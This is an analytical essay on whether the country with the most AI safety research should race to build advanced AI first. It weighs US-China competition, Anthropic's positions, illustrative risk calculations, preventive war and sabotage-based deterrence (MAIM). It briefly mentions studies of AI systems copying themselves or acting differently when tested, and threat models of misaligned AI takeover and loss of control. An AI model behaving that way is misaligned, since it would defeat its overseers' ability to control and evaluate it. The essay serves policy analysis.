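The origin of safety knowledge would matter little if all of it crossed borders as easily as a research paper, and much of it does. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that important Western essays are freely available in China, that large technology and finance outlets cover them and that nobody systematically politicises them. Chinese researchers also publish close counterparts of Western experiments, for example on whether an AI system can copy itself and whether it behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested.

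But a developer needs more than published papers. Anthropic argued that, besides safety research, a company needs the institutional knowledge to build the latest findings into real systems quickly. Some safety research also requires full access to a large model, which usually means working for the company that made it. These skills probably spread slowly, because people have to learn them on the job.

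However, this reply changes the argument. The part that is hard to copy is practical experience with the most advanced systems, which a country does not gain by having the oldest institutes. If another country's companies began to do more safety work on better models, they could overtake the pioneers within a few years.

The Chinese field has already grown faster than one might have expected. In 2023, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* said that an appeal to altruism was doomed to fail, but that plenty of bright students and recently laid-off researchers were eager to get into "the next big thing" early. By mid-2026, the host of *Nathan Goes to China* estimated that English-speaking countries produced between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month, which is anywhere from the same as China's output to several times as much. Paper counts don't measure quality, but the number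 of people working on a subject can evidently change a lot in three years.

#### Developers and governments have to listen

The country with the best safety researchers might also have the most reckless companies, in which case its expertise would produce only warnings. In 2023, for example, well-known researchers and public figures signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the companies did not pause.

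Safety advocates' influence on AI companies is a better argument for favoring their country than the mere existence of experts there. One participant in the discussion of existential risk observed that American safety advocates almost certainly have more influence on the leaders of American laboratories than on those of Chinese ones. They know the American leaders, and some used to work for them. If advocates can persuade the leading company to pause, it matters that its leaders are willing to listen to them.

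Government is harder to persuade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on modest requests such as transparency laws, controls on chip exports and data on AI's effects on jobs. He thought these measures inadequate, but wrote that they "have felt like all that was possible". Anthropic is one of the richest and best-connected members of the world's oldest safety community, yet it had scaled down its requests to what its government might accept.

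Expertise that a government ignores today may still be useful later. Amodei thought the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable within a few months, and the modest measures were partly meant to make a fast response possible. A government that suddenly wants help can get it sooner if the experts are already in the country and have thought about what to do.

News of accidents matters too, because people can't respond to a failure they never hear about. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion about American and Chinese AGI argued that censorship and state control of the media would make the world less likely to learn of near-disasters and reckless decisions in China. A sceptic replied that top laboratories publish little wherever they are. That objection is stronger for what companies volunteer than for what employees and journalists can reveal against a company's wishes.

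### How much extra danger would cancel the gain

Even if American developers are safer, racing to put them first can cancel the advantage, as the earlier example of countries X and Y showed. In a variation on that example, the invented risk of catastrophe is still 10 percent if the safer country (now called A) builds transformative AI first and 20 percent if the other (B) does, but A starts with a 70 percent chance of being first.

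The total risk is then

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 percent.

Now A makes an effort that raises its chance of being first to 90 percent. If nothing else changes, the total risk becomes

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 percent.

The gain is two percentage points. But the total returns to 13 percent (11 × 1.18) if the effort makes both countries more careless and raises each one's risk by about 18 percent, from 10 to 11.8 percent for A and from 20 to 23.6 percent for B. If only A became more careless, the gain would disappear once its risk reached about 12.2 percent.

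The amount of extra danger that the argument can tolerate varies a great deal with the starting numbers:

| Risk if A is first | Risk if B is first | A's chance of being first | Total risk | Rise in both risks that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 70% → 90% | 13% → 11% | 18% |
| 10% | 40% | 70% → 90% | 19% → 13% | 46% |
| 10% | 12% | 70% → 90% | 10.6% → 10.2% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% → 75% | 13% → 12.5% | 4% |
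| 50% | 60% | 70% → 90% | 53% → 51% | 4% |

A narrow gap between the countries again leaves little room for haste. The bottom row shows the risks that a pessimist about alignment might expect. The gap is still ten points and the gain is still two, but when both risks are this high, a small proportional increase in them is enough to eliminate the gain.

Nobody can estimate these risks to within two percentage points, so the calculation can't tell a government what to do. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (niplav, 2024) addresses the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn from a range of guesses. To niplav's surprise, racing came out better than not racing. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the community argument without considering it. But repeating the calculation doesn't improve the guesses, and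 someone who expects a race to do more damage to safety can get the opposite answer from the same method.

The calculation also assumes that only the first system matters. In reality, the choice is rarely between American AGI and Chinese AGI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested that the choice is more like whether Chinese AGI follows American AGI by 6 to 12 months or by 3 to 6 months. If both countries build a system, the risks are 10 and 20 percent as before, and either system can cause a catastrophe independently of the other, then the total risk is 28 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), whoever is first. Being first would reduce the danger only if the winner used its head start to protect the world from the second system or to make that system safer.

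A sprint can also rule out better options. Suppose it would prevent an agreement that could cut the risk to 5 percent. If there is a 25 percent chance of reaching that agreement without a sprint, the total risk of not sprinting is 11 percent (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 13), the same as the risk of sprinting. If the chance is higher, A should not sprint, even if sprinting makes nobody more careless.

Or A could help B be more careful. If A's chance of being first stays at 70 percent and B's risk falls from 20 to about 13.3 percent, the total is again 11 percent. So anyone confident that A's researchers know how to reduce the risk also has a reason to want them to share what they know, at least the parts that wouldn't help B go faster.

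How much A has to hurry depends partly on how much its precautions slow it down. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect the American lead so little that it is unclear whether they would shorten or lengthen it. If so, American developers can be careful without a special effort to stay ahead. But if safety measures cause so little delay, the Chinese could adopt the same ones without falling further behind, and the gap in risk on which the case for A depends might not last.

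### The company version

Anthropic has made a similar argument about companies. Askell and colleagues write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers focused on safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. They call this "a calculated bet".

*Core views on AI safety* gives three reasons why safety researchers need access to advanced models. Anthropic believed that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers without such systems could not study them. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody needs to have one to prove it.

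Anthropic admitted that this creates a hard trade-off, since a company that builds advanced models to study them may speed up what it fears. As an example of restraint, it said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release models when the gap between Claude and what was publicly available had narrowed.

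Anthropic's argument about which companies should build advanced AI applies in part to countries. If someone will build it anyway, it is natural to want the builder to understand the risks. But countries differ from companies in ways that weaken the conclusion.

In a country that leaves AI to private firms, each company's managers decide what it trains and releases, and policies that help the country lead help its careless firms as well as its careful ones. Suppose country A in the example has two companies that are equally likely to win within A, and the risk is 5 percent with one and 15 percent with the other. A's average risk is then 10 percent. If a national sprint favours the faster and more careless company, so that it wins three times out of four, A's risk rises to 12.5 percent, which is above the 12.2 percent at which the sprint stops being worthwhile.

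A small company can also more easily say that advanced AI is "coming regardless." If one developer among many had never existed, the others would probably have carried on much the same. The United States can't reason that way about China, because when there are two main rivals, what one does affects how fast the other goes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that even talking about a race can help to start one.

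Companies are also subject to governments that could make all of them slow down together, but no world government can do this for the United States and China. A safety-focused company can take part in the race while asking the state to regulate it, whereas a country that joins a race has to negotiate any slowdown with its rivals.

In a May 2026 paper called *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, Anthropic called on the United States and its allies to close the loopholes in chip export controls and to stop Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones. They might then secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Much of the paper's case is about democracy, but part of it is about safety. According to The Decoder, Anthropic warned that a neck-and-neck race would erode safety standards. Anthropic also supports discussing AI safety with Chinese experts, and expected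 a large lead to help those discussions.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, compares the company's papers and Amodei's essays to religious doctrine, held without question or any willingness to consider contrary evidence. This is harsh, since Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its whole picture of AI progress might be "completely wrongheaded". The criticism is fairer when applied to the claim that a bigger American lead would improve safety, because that depends on how China responds. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese laboratories that the export controls would hold back, so it would benefit from the policy even if the safety argument were wrong.

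### Who makes the argument

Others besides Anthropic have an interest in this argument. Those who say the country with the most safety research should build advanced AI first are usually safety researchers in that country, or their friends and admirers there. They may be right, but they are also praising their own work or that of people they admire.

Some people who prefer an American victory know that safety is only part of their reason. In a discussion of existential risk, one participant's list of reasons for wanting that outcome included the half-conscious feeling that it would be better for one's own nation to end the world than for the Chinese to do it. Another had seen the same people stress either the danger of AI takeover or the badness of Chinese values, depending on whom they were with. A third attributed perhaps two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory to a greater risk of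 takeover by misaligned AI, and three-fifths to a worse future if no such takeover happened. By that estimate, safety accounts for less than half of the case for preferring the United States.

Suspicion of motives applies to both sides, because nearly everyone who knows enough to compare the two communities belongs to one of them. According to the introduction to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, AI safety is much more advanced in China than people generally appreciate. Tse and Ng work on AI safety in Beijing, and they too would like others to take their field seriously.

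Concessions from people who lean the other way are better evidence than either side's praise of itself. *China won't win the AI race*, which was written to question the preference for the United States, grants that American laboratories take more care, but finds no compelling evidence that Chinese models are less safe in practice. This supports the view that the Americans try harder, but leaves open how much safer that effort makes their models.

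The community argument would favor China if Chinese laboratories came to employ more safety researchers than American ones, published stricter policies and stuck to them. A supporter who cares only about safe construction would then have to want China to win. Many supporters still would not, so their real reason for preferring the United States must be something other than its safety research.

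## The case for a lead by democracies

Many people who want the United States to be the first to build advanced AI care mainly about who gives the system its orders. A superintelligence that obeyed its makers would give their government enormous power over its own citizens and over other countries. These people would rather give that power to politicians who have to face voters, courts and newspapers than to the leaders of a one-party state.

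The case for a lead by democracies rests on the assumption that people can get the system to obey them, which is the main difficulty in the community argument. The two arguments also favour different countries. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are democracies too, so on the democracy argument an AGI built in Seoul should be about as welcome as one built in London, even if London has many more safety researchers.

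The argument's best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would improve health and reduce poverty, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace. He feared the opposite, because autocrats rely heavily on propaganda and surveillance, and AI would probably improve both.

### Rule without enforcers

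A dictator depends on police officers to make arrests and soldiers to fire on crowds, and any of them may refuse. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI would remove this limit. Swarms of armed drones could defeat an army or follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. A chatbot with years of information about someone might talk that person into almost any belief. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could plan how to use the other tools.

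Such a regime might be impossible to overthrow. Amodei points out that a balance of power between countries would not help the regime's people, because several AI-armed governments could deter one another while each repressed its own population.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites Xinjiang, where state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers could not have managed alone. The Chinese Communist Party also uses AI for censorship and hacking, and China exports surveillance technology to other autocrats. A government that already uses AI this way would probably use more powerful AI for the same purposes. It is less certain whether AI could replace human enforcers altogether, since no state has yet tried.

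It is also unclear how an American lead would help people in China. A government doesn't need the best AI to watch its own citizens, and Amodei concedes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China. Even in Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, China gets that year's American capabilities in 2029 or 2030. The lead would therefore delay when the Party gets these tools by a year or two, unless other countries used the time to stop it from using them.

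Amodei wants an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity, and he thinks a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies. He also wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which a government with nuclear weapons might well regard as an attack.

### Setting the terms for everyone else

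A lead would matter more in relations between countries. Anthropic argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is created will shape the rules for it everywhere. This influence would come partly from military strength and partly from trade, because a country whose economy runs on Chinese or American data centres depends on the supplier.

Amodei compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that being three years behind could be like sending medieval swordsmen against Second World War marines. Supporters of a democratic lead also cite the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had much better sensors and guided weapons, and it destroyed one of the world's largest armies in about 100 hours of ground fighting, with fewer than 300 coalition deaths.

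Nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side. Amodei worries that AI could find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. He isn't sure that any of this is feasible, but thinks too much is at stake to rely on deterrence.

The advantage in the Gulf took decades to build. A one- or two-year lead in AI would be worth as much only if AI compressed decades of weapons research into that time and factories could produce the new weapons just as fast. If factories could not keep up, the leader would have better designs than its rival but much the same army.

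Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" to secure the lead. A coalition of democracies would protect its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until even its opponents were better off accepting the bargain than competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

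He also hoped that democracies could then weaken censorship. If autocrats couldn't block AI services, dissidents could get first-rate advice from them on how to organise a peaceful movement. This depends on a technical advantage in getting information past censors, and he admitted that success was not assured.

By mid-2026, Amodei had worked out the terms for joining a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips, defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. Countries that were not natural allies could join if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the result as democracies walling themselves off from autocracies.

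### Anthropic's two scenarios

In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, when it expects transformative AI to exist. The outcome depends largely on whether the United States tightens its controls on chips and on access to American models.

| | Democracies have a commanding lead | China keeps up |
|---|---|---|
| The best models | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing | Chinese models are a few months behind |
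| Use at home | AI drives rapid growth in America | China puts slightly weaker models to work more effectively |
| World markets | Few countries outside a narrow group of autocracies buy Chinese AI | Cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Security | AI strengthens democracies' defences and deters attacks | Chinese military hackers get into critical systems in most countries |
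| Influence | Democracies set the rules and gain leverage over Beijing | Beijing gains influence over the countries that rely on its systems |

American models are ahead in both columns. The paper's introduction warns that China might overtake the United States, but the bad scenario is a near tie in which China makes better use of what it has. Anthropic also dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won. On this view, which country builds advanced AI first matters less than how far ahead it is and what it does next.

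The paper's military evidence is that the Chinese army has bought commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The paper also discusses Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software and combines them into attacks. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build something like it, the Chinese Communist Party would have had it first and could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A similar fear about the United States already exists in China, where an analyst reacted to Mythos Preview by writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

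The American and Chinese governments both pursue military uses of AI. The Decoder notes that critics point to Anthropic's own $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anyone who prefers American military AI to Chinese needs another reason, such as a difference in who can remove each country's leaders.

Both scenarios leave out the dangers that an AI system escapes its makers' control or that an American government uses one against its own people. They also leave out the possibility that the United States and China agree to slow down together.

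Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to hold back. It also recommends that Washington promote exports of American AI, which would bring American companies more customers. A few weeks later, it filed draft papers for a stock market listing, according to The Decoder. Some critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition. These interests are a good reason to check its forecasts, but they have no bearing on what happened in Xinjiang.

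### Power inside the leading country

Democracies also depend on people who may refuse orders. If a president told soldiers to fire on peaceful protesters, some soldiers would probably disobey, but autonomous drones would fire. So the argument about enforcers applies to the United States as well as China.

Amodei accepts this. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize or hold power, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of other undemocratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies such as his own. AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from using its army and spies at home. He adds that some democracies are already letting those safeguards erode. The American government, for example, could probably record every conversation held in public without violating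 the constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to them all, but an AI system could do so and work out how loyal each speaker was.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Several of the remedies restrict democracies. Amodei would have them use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. His later proposals include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an "off switch" for them that courts or a legal panel could control. He also wants anyone in a legal dispute with the government to have AI as capable as the government's.

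Amodei complains that laws take years to pass while AI changes in months. A country that hurries to gain the lead may therefore have the drones before it has laws to control them.

A large lead also removes foreign governments as a check. Here is a rough way to see what that could cost. China has about 17 percent of the world's people and the United States about 4 percent. Suppose that under a balance of power China becomes a permanent AI-run dictatorship, and that there is a chance q, between 0 and 1, that the United States becomes one too. The expected share of humanity living under such a regime is then

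17 + 4q percent.

Now suppose the United States has a monopoly on powerful AI, and there is the same chance q that somebody seizes it and rules the world. If the Americans would otherwise free China, the expected share is 100q percent, which is better than the balance of power as long as q is below about 18 percent. If they would leave China's government alone, the expected share is 17 + 83q percent, which is worse than the balance of power whenever q is above zero.

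The calculation leaves out war, other autocracies and the chance that the balance shifts towards China. It also uses the same q in both cases, though a monopoly would be a much bigger prize for anyone tempted to seize it. But it shows that much depends on what the winner would do for people outside its borders, which supporters of a democratic lead seldom discuss in detail.

### People who live in neither country

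People in Kenya or Indonesia, unlike American voters, cannot remove a US president who abuses AI, so how a superpower treats foreigners may matter more to them than how it chooses its leaders.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of Amodei's January essay, argues that being authoritarian is an internal characteristic of a country, and that the proper test is whether a state is aggressive beyond its borders. Current Affairs calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" because it divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points out that the United States had just invaded a sovereign country. One commenter in an online discussion observed that someone who lives far from both powers is more likely to be bombed by the United States than by China. Another writer cited a Gallup poll in which more people around the world disapproved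 than approved of each superpower.

This is a serious objection, but a country's past behaviour is an imperfect guide. China may have fought fewer distant wars because it had less power to fight them, and neither country's record shows what its government would do if nobody could resist it. China's neighbours also have more to fear from it than distant countries do. Amodei says democracies should help defend Taiwan against cyberattacks.

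His coalition offers third countries a lot, including faster access to AI's benefits and help with defence. But the founding members would write the terms, and a country that rejected them would not get the coalition's chips.

### How bad would a future led by the Party be?

Some people in online forums have tried to answer this without assuming that the Party would always behave as it does now. One of them, an Australian with broadly utilitarian views, gave several reasons why life might be better than pessimists expect. A government that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from dissent and might police speech less. Superintelligent planners would probably avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. The average person might be fairly well off.

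The same writer also gave reasons for doubt. Entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed their control, and free speech is worth less when it can't change anything. The writer worried more that a society run by a few party leaders might stop making moral progress. Much of that progress, such as the growing concern for women, minorities and animals, came from societies where people could argue for unpopular ideas. Taiwan has a similar cultural heritage and is much more liberal, so the problem is the Party's system of government, not Chinese culture. The writer ended up preferring an American lead but had little confidence that it would reduce the risk of war.

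Others disagreed. One slightly preferred a future dominated by the Party, despite a family history of trouble with it. This was partly from fear that religious beliefs about eternal punishment would influence a Western future. Researchers answered with an online survey in which about 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme, everlasting punishment, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. Online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable, and the gap is small, but the result does not support the fear that Americans are more vengeful.

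The comparison between America and China also depends on when advanced AI arrives. One participant granted that an obedient superintelligence in the Chinese Communist Party's hands might be no worse than one in the current American administration's, but expected the next administration to be better. The people in office matter a great deal if the system arrives within a couple of years, but if it arrives later, it makes more sense to compare the two countries' constitutions. Sceptics also doubted that Americans would share the wealth from AI fairly, given how unequally they share what they have now.

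All these comparisons assume that the winner can direct the system.

### If nobody controls the system

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects that assumption in *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 post that names Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner among those pushing the entente strategy. In an ordinary arms race, he argues, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He calls the contest for AGI a "suicide race" because researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so both sides lose if either finishes. He also expects China to compete harder if the United States tries to win.

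Tegmark doesn't accept well-behaved chatbots as evidence that AI can be controlled. He thinks most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

His alternative is *tool AI*, the term *The Hopium Wars* uses for controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each country would adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show, with numbers, that the risk was low enough. Once the United States and China had such standards, they could press all other countries to adopt them.

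This would deal with loss of control, but it would not prevent surveillance. A system that reads a population's messages and picks out the disloyal is a tool in Tegmark's sense, and so is a drone that obeys orders. People who mainly fear permanent dictatorship therefore have reason to worry even if nobody builds AGI. One reader replied that the disagreement is about which danger is greater, and suspected that Amodei thinks lasting authoritarianism is much more likely than an AI catastrophe.

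The importance of the builder's values, like that of its safety expertise, thus depends on how hard control is. Let a be the chance that a country's system obeys its makers, and v the value, from 0 to 100, of the future those makers would bring about. If a future without human control is worth 0, having country A build first is worth a × v for that country, and the advantage of A over B is

(difference in a) × (average v) + (difference in v) × (average a).

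The first term is what A gains from its expertise, and the second is what it gains from its politics. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, A's future is worth 80 and B's is worth 40.

| How hard control is | Chance of control, A and B | Advantage of A | From expertise | From politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% and 96% | 40 | 1.2 | 38.8 |
| Hard but possible | 60% and 30% | 36 | 18 | 18 |
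| Nearly impossible | 4% and 2% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If advanced AI is easy to control, almost all of A's advantage is political. If control is nearly impossible, neither the political difference nor the difference in safety expertise matters much. Both arguments are important only if control is difficult but achievable, so anyone who relies heavily on both has to believe that control is in that range.

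The best use of effort also depends on how hard control is. Suppose a sprint raises A's chance of being first from 70 to 90 percent without making either country more careless. If control is easy, the sprint adds 8 points to the expected value of the future, while making control perfect in both countries would add only 1.6. If control is nearly impossible, the sprint adds about half a point, while doubling both countries' small chances of control would add about 2.5.

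## The objections to having any one country win

Comparing two countries' safety research or constitutions matters only if one of them ought to win, and two groups of critics think neither should. The first group thinks that trying to win would cause the disasters the winner hopes to prevent. The second wants several powers to have advanced AI, so that none of them can dictate to the rest. Many people in the first group would prefer that nobody build superintelligence for a long time, while someone in the second may be content for several countries to have it at once.

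### How trying to win could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue against an American sprint to advanced AI using two premises held by its supporters, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments care above all about survival. To be decisive, the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals who saw it coming could keep pace or interfere. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since even a much stronger country hesitates to attack one that can destroy its cities.

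If all this is true, a nuclear-armed rival has a strong reason to stop the American project before it succeeds. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles and hope the war stays small. Katzke and Futerman consider this a rational gamble for a government that otherwise expects to lose its independence.

The premises also make loss of control more likely. A system that surpasses every army and every other AI must have improved extremely fast. Safety methods that worked on its predecessors might fail, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. Losing control of the system would also be worse, because by assumption it could defeat any military.

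Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over the rest of the world, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think such a system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. They doubt a hurried, secret project would leave time to work out how to do this.

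The winning country has to survive all three dangers. If it had an 80 percent chance of surviving each one (a figure invented for illustration), its chance of surviving all three would be about 51 percent.

The argument works best against people who expect a sudden and overwhelming superintelligence. It is weaker against someone who expects gradual progress and wants American companies to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. A different objection applies to gradual progress. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that military technology has always spread to other countries able to build it, and that AI will spread even faster. On that view, the contest never ends and a temporary lead brings little benefit, so there is little reason to take large risks for one.

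### What a sprint does to safety work

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that a country is racing when it acts mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. They ask whether racing serves that country's own interests, leaving aside everyone else's.

They list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned system could take over. Somebody could use an obedient one to seize power. A frightened rival could start a preventive war. A series of disruptions could wear societies down until they collapsed. Or competition could push people to hand over one decision after another to AI, until humans no longer controlled anything important. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of a misaligned takeover. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and working institutions, which a country can't develop faster by buying more chips.

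Supporters of racing answer the alignment objection by saying, like Anthropic, that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. Researchers may soon use those systems as assistants too, so slowing down AI would slow down safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that safety depends on how much safety work researchers finish before developers reach each new level of ability. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. They assume that a slower developer would use the extra months for safety.

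Racing also makes safety tests less useful. Much of safety research consists of looking for dangerous abilities or hidden aims in new models, and a bad result helps only if the developer is able to stop or slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow the term *capability restraint* for this ability. A racing country has little of it, so racing to put the country with the best safety researchers first could waste some of their expertise.

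Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on alignment at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he had to assume that China would not attack first, and that Washington would either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. He also had to assume that Washington would care about alignment, but they find that the Trump administration has shown little interest in it.

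### Whether anyone could win outright

A decisive advantage may require a much larger lead than a race is likely to produce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

Spies could shorten the lead as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where only the top level can withstand the best-equipped governments. A thief who copied a model's weights and knew how to run it would catch up at once. Katzke and Futerman argue that weak security would let rivals keep pace by stealing American research, as the Soviet Union did with secrets from the Manhattan Project, while security strong enough to keep spies out would give rivals more reason to attack.

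An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could give one country a wide lead before its rivals had time to steal the technology. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that had lost control of its AI would not dominate other countries.

Doubts that building advanced AI first would let a country dominate others make racing less attractive. They also weaken the objection that racing could lead to war, since rivals would not need to bomb a project that couldn't give its owner dominance. The two objections are compatible only if governments might fear an advantage that does not exist. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that a foreign government could find the threat alarming enough to act on while experts were still arguing about whether it was possible.

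### Attacking a rival before it finishes

Governments have considered such attacks before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a racing country might escape attack and find none convincing. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. It might hide the project, but a project of that size needs enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers whose movements others can follow. Or its rivals might think they were winning, but then the race would be very close, and nobody would have the spare time for safety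 that supporters of a lead hope for.

Retaliation, which has kept nuclear powers from attacking one another, may not work here. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows the difference with a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth trying only if the gain from success exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage if the strike fails and I is the cost of the attempt. If D is 100 and I is 10, the gain has to exceed 120 when the strike has an even chance of working, and 1,000 when the chance is one in ten. Submarines and hidden missiles keep π low, so both sides wait, and waiting is safe.

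In the paper's AGI race, waiting is unsafe. If the rival succeeds, it dominates the country that waited, which can no longer retaliate. If the rival loses control of its AI, the country that waited suffers the disaster anyway. Fear of disaster therefore restrains countries less than it does in a nuclear standoff. This result assumes that the winner's domination would be absolute, which is the point in dispute.

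Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. But they think the risk would increase if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. War could therefore come from an ordinary crisis that AI had made worse, even if nobody had planned a preventive attack.

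### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of attack to create stability. Under what they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, any country that tried to gain dominance through AI could expect its rivals to disable the project. They might secretly sabotage the training of a model or, if that failed, physically damage the data centre. Knowing this, no government would try. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM rivals threaten to act before the dangerous system exists.

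Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments state in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and allow some view of what goes on inside them. Sabotage could also be used against a rival that seemed about to lose control of its AI, when retaliating afterwards would be too late.

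Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence feature by feature. Some of their points build on Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary on the proposal from RAND. These are the main differences:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | The launch of missiles | No obvious point, because AI improves gradually |
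| Whether the other side can see it | Yes, in time to react | Perhaps not, if data centres are hidden or outsiders misjudge a system |
| Whether it is clear who attacked | Yes | Perhaps not, because AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Whether the response works | Almost certainly | Uncertain, because the owner can rebuild or move the project |
| Whether the weapon could act on its own | Very unlikely | Possible |

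The threat may also be hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government considering sabotage would have to weigh possible future domination against possible nuclear war now. The Americans could also promise massive retaliation, strengthen their data centres and hide their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

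A defender of the proposal, replying under their article, suggested that no country be allowed to set thousands of AI systems to do AI research without human help. The defender expected such an effort to take months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* likewise treats fully automated research as the most plausible route to dominance. This limit is clearer than "superintelligence", but it is hard to tell from outside whether a country has crossed it. Satellite photos of a data centre don't show whether humans are still directing the research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the idea depends on others being able to detect and interrupt some stage of progress in time.

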